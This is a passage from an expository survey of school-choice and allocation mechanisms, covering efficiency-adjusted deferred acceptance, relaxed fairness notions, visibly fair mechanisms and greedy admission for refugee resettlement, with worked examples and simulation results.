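Balancing each age group separately works almost as well as balancing only the total. This is useful because infants are more expensive to care for than older children, and a ward that sends five-year-olds elsewhere might not want to receive babies in return.

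The average gains were modest. In Tokyo, balance in total was worth as much to families as a 3.5 percent cut in travel time, compared with 8.4 percent for full integration. Children whose nearest daycare is across a border gained more than others, but some children who did not cross a border also gained, by taking seats that transfers had freed. Of the children who did better under balance in total, this group made up 27 percent in Tokyo and 46 percent in Koriyama.

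No child does worse under either balance rule than with separate matches. The same is true of full integration in Tokyo, where the simulation kept residents' priority. In Koriyama, full integration ranked all children in one order, so some could lose a place to a child from another part of the city.

The results for Tokyo are less certain than those for Koriyama. Kamada and colleagues had preference lists from only one ward, Bunkyo, and assigned daycares elsewhere a quality drawn at random from the estimates for Bunkyo. They also had no data on where parents work, so they may have underestimated the value of crossing a border. In both cities, they assumed that families would report their preferences truthfully under the new rules.

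The estimates also include only transfers that respect every priority. If each child already had a place and kept one, the balance rule would fix the number of children in each municipality. This constraint is M-convex, so top trading cycles could find an efficient set of transfers. However, some children would then be passed over at a daycare they wanted in favor of a child with lower priority.

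## Relaxing priorities to gain efficiency, 2010 to 2026

Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship (SD) override any priority that blocks an improvement, while deferred acceptance (DA) overrides none. Many of the mechanisms that economists have proposed since 2010 override only some. They differ mainly in whose priorities they override and in whether those students could have gained anything from those priorities.

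### Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance

In Roth's three-student example, student 3's application to school a costs students 1 and 2 their first choices and does nothing for her. Kesten (2010), in *School Choice with Consent*, proposed asking students in advance whether they would waive a priority of this kind. His mechanism, efficiency-adjusted DA (EADA), looks for students he calls interrupters. A student is an interrupter at a school if it holds her provisionally, rejects someone else in the meantime, and later rejects her too. The mechanism works as follows:

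1. It runs DA.
2. It finds the last round in which a school rejects an interrupter who has agreed to the waiver.
3. It removes that school from her list and runs DA again.
4. It repeats these steps until no such interrupter remains.

In Roth's example, student 3 is an interrupter at school a. If a is removed from her list, she still goes to c, and the other two students get their first choices.

An example with four students and three one-seat schools shows why the procedure starts with the last interrupter.

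| Student | Preferences, best first | School | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beech, Ash | Ash | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Ash, Cedar, Beech | Beech | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3 | Beech, Cedar | Cedar | 3, 4, 2 |
| 4 | Cedar | | |

Under DA, Beech holds student 3 and rejects student 1, who takes Ash from student 2. Student 2 applies to Cedar, is rejected in favor of student 4, and then takes Beech from student 3. Student 3 takes Cedar from student 4, who ends up without a school.

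Student 3 is an interrupter at Beech, and student 4, who is rejected later, is one at Cedar. If everyone has consented, EADA removes Cedar from student 4's list. Student 2 then gets Cedar and student 3 keeps Beech, so both do better than under DA and nobody does worse. If the procedure instead began by removing Beech from student 3's list, students 1 and 2 would get their first choices, but student 3 would be left with Cedar and would regret having consented.

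Under Kesten's procedure, a student's consent does not affect her own assignment. *Legal Assignments and fast EADAM with consent* (2018) restates this theorem, along with the result that the outcome is efficient if everyone consents and that, if some students refuse, no matching that respects their priorities dominates it.

### Incentives under the waiver

With consent, EADA dominates DA, so it cannot be strategy-proof, by the 2009 theorem of Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth. Suppose student 1 in Roth's example would accept only b. If she reports this, both mechanisms give a to student 3 and b to student 2, and leave her without a school. If she falsely lists a as her second choice, she pushes student 3 out of a, which makes student 3 an interrupter. EADA then removes a from student 3's list, and student 1 gets b. Under DA, the same lie would send her to a, which she does not want.

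Because of the lie, student 3 loses her first choice and is left at c. Her consent cannot affect her own place once the lists have been submitted, but others may submit different lists because they expect her to consent.

In *School Choice with Consent*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024) tested in the laboratory how people respond to these incentives. They compared DA with three versions of EADA, in which participants could opt in to the waiver, could opt out of it, or had no choice about it. The experiment used three markets that differed in the number of rejection cycles, the chains of rejections that EADA undoes.

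| Market | Could anyone gain by misreporting under EADA? | Rejection cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 |

All three versions of EADA led to more efficient matchings than DA. Participants also reported truthfully more often under EADA, even in the markets where lying could benefit them. When they had a choice, more than half waived their priorities, and making consent the default did not raise that share. Compulsory waivers led to more efficient matchings than voluntary ones, but less truthful reporting.

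Cerrone and her co-authors suggest that EADA is so complicated that people give up trying to manipulate it and report their true preferences. If so, the effect might fade in a real school system, where parents can pass on advice from year to year.

In 2019, the Flemish education ministry took the first steps toward adopting EADA. A decree of that year forbids a final assignment in which two students each hold a place that the other prefers. Ordinary DA can violate this rule, as Roth's example shows.

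### Overriding priorities without consent

Consent cannot remove all the inefficiency if some students refuse. In *Justifiable Priority Violations*, Ortega and Arribillaga (2026) considered mechanisms that never penalise a student for consenting and whose outcome is never dominated by another matching that respects the refusals. They proved that any such mechanism sometimes produces an inefficient matching even though an efficient one that respects the same refusals exists.

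Their alternative does not require students' consent. They call a student unimprovable if no matching that dominates the DA outcome would give her a better place. A mechanism may override the priority of an unimprovable student or of a student who gains from the change. It may not override the priority of a student who gains nothing from the chosen improvement but could have gained from a different one.

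In the example with Ash, Beech and Cedar, student 4 is unimprovable because nobody would trade for her place. Students 2 and 3 may therefore swap their DA places, which overrides only student 4's priority at Cedar. Students 1 and 2 could also swap, but that would override the priority of student 3 at Beech, and she could have had Beech. EADA would carry out the second swap if student 3 consented and student 4 refused.

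A justifiable improvement exists whenever the DA outcome is inefficient, but it may not reach full efficiency. Ortega and Arribillaga's algorithm starts with trades that override only unimprovable students, then also allows trades that override students who have already gained. It ends at a matching that no other justifiable matching dominates. They compared it with EADA using data on 64,893 students in Chile, assuming truthful reports. With realistic rates of consent, EADA protected priorities better than the new algorithm but helped fewer students. Like EADA, the new algorithm dominates DA, so it is not strategy-proof.

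### Tolerating small differences in priority

A district could instead ignore minor priority violations. Hamdan (2026), in *Very Justified Envy*, counts a student's justified envy only if she is more than *k* places above the other student in the school's priority order. In Roth's example, student 3 is one place above student 2 at school a, so a threshold of *k* = 1 would allow the efficient swap.

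With *n* students, an efficient matching that meets this standard is guaranteed to exist only if the threshold *k* is at least *n* − 2, which permits almost every violation. In the example that proves this, three students compete for two schools, and every student ranked between them in the priority orders wants a different school. A large gap in rank may therefore contain nobody who wants the seat, so the size of the gap is a crude measure of how strong a claim is.

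Hamdan's mechanism modifies DA so that a new applicant to a full school can displace another student only if she outranks that student by more than *k* places. With *k* = 0 it is DA, and with the largest possible *k* it is the mechanism Boston once used. It is strategy-proof only when *k* = 0 and efficient only when *k* is at its maximum. For values in between, even a fair matching can sometimes dominate its outcome.

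In simulations of random markets with 100 students and 100 one-seat schools, an average of 21 students got their first choice under DA, 38 with a threshold of 25, and 63 under the Boston mechanism. The average number of cases of justified envy rose from 0 to 47 and then to 112. But the gains in first choices are not Pareto improvements. In one of Hamdan's examples, a student who is assigned a school under DA is left unassigned when *k* is 1. The simulations also assume that students report their preferences truthfully, which is least plausible under the Boston mechanism.

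### Limiting the number of people a student envies

Kesten and Hamdan assume that capacities are the only constraint. Cho and colleagues allow any hereditary constraint and let each student have justified envy toward at most *k* others, where *k* = 0 is ordinary fairness.

No limit below the maximum of *n* − 1 is always compatible with nonwastefulness. Suppose that *n* students apply to *n* one-seat colleges, which may admit only *n* − 1 students in total. Each student has a different first choice, and each college ranks last the student who likes it best. The rest of the example's preferences ensure that every nonwasteful matching gives all but one student their first choice. The other *n* − 1 students then all attend colleges that rank the student left out above them.

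Cho and colleagues therefore offer two strategy-proof mechanisms, one that guarantees efficiency and one that guarantees a chosen *k*. The efficient one is SD with an order built from last to first. For each student, it counts the others whom at least one college ranks below her. It puts the student with the lowest count last, removes her, and repeats the count among the rest. Under SD, a student can have justified envy only toward students who chose before her and whom some college ranks below her. The highest count any student has when she is placed is therefore an upper limit on envy, for any student preferences and quotas.

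In simulations with 200 students and 20 colleges, this guaranteed limit on justified envy fell below ten people when the colleges' rankings were fairly similar. Actual envy was lower. In markets where shared resources determined the colleges' capacities, no student had justified envy toward more than about four others on average.

The other mechanism works as follows:

1. It selects *k* students without looking at their preferences, and they choose places by SD.
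2. It uses their lists to predict demand. It assigns imaginary copies of these students until the colleges can take no more, and sets a cap for each college accordingly.
3. It runs DA for everyone else with these caps.

The students in the third step can have justified envy only toward the *k* who chose first. Ordinary artificial caps are the case *k* = 0. In the simulations, students on average got colleges higher on their lists even with a single student in the sample, especially when preferences were similar. If the sampled students have unusual tastes, the caps may suit nobody else. Reserving a seat at every college, where the quotas allow it, ensures that no student goes without a place while a college she wants is empty and could take her.

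This limit is based on the number of people, regardless of how strong each complaint is. It also allows everyone to envy the same few students. Cho and colleagues suggest either drawing lots or choosing people whom the public might accept as deserving priority, such as students from poor families.

### Serial dictatorship with the least expected envy

Cho and colleagues' order for serial dictatorship protects the student with the most justified envy. In *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, Hamdan instead minimises the expected number of cases of justified envy across all students. If all students rank the schools in the same random order and each school has one seat, the best order is the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the schools' priority orders.

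If students' preferences differ, the best order gives more weight to disagreements near the bottom, because later students are more likely to envy the student just before them. With independent random preferences, *n* students and *n* seats, the second student to choose envies the first with probability 1/*n*, while the last envies the one just before her with probability 1/2.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but simpler rules come reasonably close. One is to count, for each student, how many students they outrank at each school, add up these counts, and let the students with the highest totals choose first. When all students share one random preference order, this rule creates at most five times as much expected justified envy as the best choosing order. Another rule, which compares students pair by pair, creates at most four times as much.

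Neither method uses the students' preference lists to set the order. Using them could reduce envy further, but students would then have a reason to misreport their preferences to get an earlier turn. Hamdan's results cover ordinary capacities, and a distributional quota may rule out the best order.

### Mechanisms that hide priority violations

An authority can also avoid complaints by not collecting the information that would support them. Bó, Caspari and Khanna (2026), in *Visibly Fair Mechanisms*, call a mechanism visibly fair if the preferences it collects reveal no violation of priority. They study markets with a single priority order, such as an exam ranking.

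The main example is the Indian Administrative Service. Officers used to choose states roughly in order of exam results, and many ended up in or near their home regions. Since 2017, the states have been grouped into five zones. Each officer ranks the zones and the states within each zone, but doesn't rank all the states in a single list.

Suppose a quota lets only one northern officer serve in the north, and the northern officer who came second in the exam loses a northern post to a lower-ranked southerner. A complete list of her preferences would show that she preferred that post to the one she got in the south, but separate lists for the two zones would not.

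Bó and his co-authors design a mechanism for caps on how many officers from a given group may serve in a given set of states. The mechanism takes officers in exam order and closes a zone to a group once the relevant cap is full. It is strategy-proof, respects every cap and is visibly fair. But for some caps, no visibly fair mechanism that collects all the officers' lists at once is always efficient. The designer must decide in advance which comparisons to leave out, and some of these would have revealed improvements that the caps permit. In simulations, merging zones raised average welfare because officers could express more of their preferences.

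This approach doesn't make the assignment fairer in the ordinary sense. An officer may still know that someone with a worse exam result got the post she wanted, even though her form doesn't prove it.

### Cutoff and greedy admission

Under richer quotas, a school may be unable to honour a priority. In the Los Angeles example, the family of five does not fit alongside the couple, and strict fairness then keeps out the parent and child too. Ehlers and Yenmez call the family of five a priority blocker. Ordinary capacities create no priority blockers, because if any applicant fits, the next one does too.

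A locality can go through its applicants in priority order in two ways. Under cutoff admission, it stops at the first family that does not fit. Under greedy admission, it skips that family and continues. Los Angeles would take only the couple under cutoff admission, but would also take the parent and child under greedy admission. Greedy admission still protects priorities to some extent, because a locality skips a family only if turning away all the lower-priority families it has chosen would still not make room.

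Either rule can be part of the following mechanism:

1. A family without an offer applies to the best locality it has not yet tried. If there are several such families, a rule that the agency has fixed in advance determines which one applies next.
2. The locality reconsiders every family that has ever applied to it, including those it rejected, and makes offers by the cutoff or greedy rule.
3. When no family without an offer has anywhere left to apply, each family takes the best offer it holds.

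Reconsidering old applications matters under the greedy rule because a new applicant can make room for a family that did not fit before. Suppose Los Angeles already holds the family of five when the parent and child apply. It has too few places for children to take both families, so the parent and child get an offer elsewhere. The couple then applies to Los Angeles and displaces the family of five, which makes room for the parent and child. The parent and child now have two offers and choose Los Angeles.

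With cutoff admission, the mechanism finds Kamada and Kojima's best fair matching. With greedy admission, every student does at least as well as in any individually rational fair matching. To see why, take such a fair matching in which student *i* attends school *s*. Suppose *i* applies to *s*, and no student has yet applied to a school she likes less than her assignment in the fair matching. Any applicant who outranks *i* at *s* must also attend *s* in the fair matching, because otherwise she would have justified envy toward *i*. So *s* can admit *i* together with all the applicants ahead of her, and the greedy rule admits *i*. The same is true after every later application, so *i* never ends up worse off than at *s*.

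### Where greedy admission falls short

The guarantee compares the greedy outcome with fair matchings, which can be inefficient. If capacities are the only constraint, both versions are the same as DA, so Roth's example applies.

The greedy rule can also waste places when a family ends up with two offers. Suppose the second locality in the example has room for only one family, and turned away a fourth family while holding its place for the parent and child. When the parent and child leave for Los Angeles, that place stays empty, although the fourth family wants it. If the couple had applied to Los Angeles earlier, the parent and child would have fitted there at once and the fourth family would have had a place. The order of applications can therefore decide whether a family gets a place, even when every other family's placement stays the same.

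A similar chain of events can reward lying. Suppose the parent and child would accept only Los Angeles, while the couple prefers a second locality. That locality has one place and gives priority to the parent and child. If everyone is truthful, the couple goes to the second locality, the family of five goes to Los Angeles, and the parent and child get nothing. If the parent and child pretend they would also accept the second locality, they displace the couple there. The couple then applies to Los Angeles and displaces the family of five, which makes room for the parent and child to be placed in Los Angeles.

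This cannot happen if every school's constraint is a matroid. A new applicant then displaces at most one student, and never makes room for someone the school had rejected. Ehlers and Yenmez show that the greedy mechanism is then strategy-proof under every priority order. It is also nonwasteful, its outcome does not depend on the order of applications, and no other strategy-proof mechanism dominates it. The Los Angeles constraint is not a matroid, because the locality can take either the family of five alone or both smaller families, but cannot add either smaller family to the family of five.

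Matroids are exactly the constraints that give this guarantee. If one school's constraint is hereditary but not a matroid, then for some priority order, adding a school with one seat can create a market in which a student gains by misreporting, whatever the order of applications. In that market, no strategy-proof mechanism can do at least as well as the greedy one for every student. By comparison, cutoff admission is strategy-proof under every priority order only for ordinary capacities.

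A suitable priority order can still make greedy admission strategy-proof under other constraints. For example, if the only limit is on the total number of refugees, localities can rank smaller families first. Each new applicant then displaces at most one family, of the same size or larger.

### The refugee calibration

Ehlers and Yenmez compared their mechanism with knapsack DA, which Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym designed for refugee resettlement. Knapsack DA rules out a particular kind of priority violation that Ehlers and Yenmez call strong envy. A family strongly envies another if three conditions hold:

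- It prefers the other family's locality to its own place.
- It has higher priority there.
- The locality could not take the other family together with all the families that rank above that family and like the locality at least as well as their own places.

The third condition ignores resources that the lower-priority family does not need. If a locality turns away a family for lack of children's places but takes a lower-priority childless couple, the rejected family has justified envy. But it doesn't strongly envy the couple if there are enough adult places for the couple and every family ahead of it. In the Los Angeles example, the family of five does strongly envy the parent and child, because the three families together have four children and there are only three children's places. Knapsack DA gives every family the best place it can get in any individually rational matching without strong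 envy. With only one resource, it is the same as cutoff admission.

The calibration used 2017 data on 329 families and 20 localities from HIAS, the American resettlement agency. The data included family sizes, capacities and predicted employment, and localities gave priority to families with better job prospects. The families' preferences were all simulated because no data on them existed. Ehlers and Yenmez generated 100 sets of preferences for each of four patterns and tried 12 application orders for each set. The table gives the results when localities have separate limits for children, adults and seniors.

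| Simulated preferences | Families better off under greedy admission than knapsack DA | Families worse off | Families that strongly envy another under greedy admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families rank localities alike | 33.3% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Common ranking, adjusted for each family's job prospects | 29.5% | 0% | 75.9% |
| Independent rankings | 21.9% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Independent rankings, adjusted for job prospects | 19.0% | 0% | 26.7% |

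When families want the same localities, the mechanism passes over more priority blockers, so both the gains and the envy are larger. Where strong envy was most common, the affected families envied seven to eight others on average. With a single limit on the number of people, only 8 to 12 percent of families gained, and 7 to 12 percent strongly envied another family.

On average across the four patterns, greedy admission placed 90.6 percent of families under the three limits, and knapsack DA placed 79.9 percent. The share of families that could have moved alone to a locality they preferred was 11.8 percent under greedy admission, down from 48.2 percent under knapsack DA. The largest number of families that any matching could make better off than under knapsack DA, without making any family worse off, averaged 123, and greedy admission helped about 70 percent of that number.

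Families could also manipulate the mechanism in this market. In 16 of the 400 simulated cases with three limits, a limited search found a family that could gain by misreporting, and a fuller search might find more. A strategy-proof variant of knapsack DA exists, but it placed only 44.5 percent of families.

With a single limit, ranking families by size restored strategy-proofness and made the outcome efficient. It placed 3.1 percent more families than greedy admission with the employment-based priorities, and the average rank of a family's placement on its own list improved from 5.0 to 3.5. But total predicted employment fell by 3.6 percent, and an average of 6.5 fewer families with five or more members were placed.

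### Whether priorities should stay strict

Courts have treated priorities as rights. Amsterdam's court of appeal ruled that students could not trade the school places they had received under a version of DA. A student with a bad lottery number could use a trade to get ahead of one with a better number, which the court considered incompatible with equal opportunity. It also warned that students would apply to popular schools just to have something to trade. Bó and colleagues cite parliamentary testimony that priority violations in Italian teacher transfers lead to more than 1,000 lawsuits a year. A rule without exceptions is easy to explain to a disappointed applicant and leaves a judge little to interpret.

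Voluntary waivers address part of the court's objection. In a private trade, two students override a third student's priority without asking her, while Kesten's mechanism does so only if she has agreed. Ortega and Arribillaga go further and argue that an unimprovable student has no reasonable complaint even if she did not consent, since no improvement on DA could have helped her. This is a good argument when a student's priority only blocks others, but it does not address the court's concern about truthful reporting, because any mechanism that dominates DA gives someone a reason to lie.

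The reply is less complete for greedy admission. A skipped family is no worse off than under strict fairness, but it may have gained from a different improvement that the mechanism did not choose. How much this matters depends on why the family has priority. In the refugee calibration, priority reflects a forecast of employment, not an earned right. With three limits, greedy admission raised total predicted employment by about three percentage points of the maximum possible, mainly because it placed more families. Strictly enforcing these priorities would therefore have lowered the predicted employment they were meant to increase.
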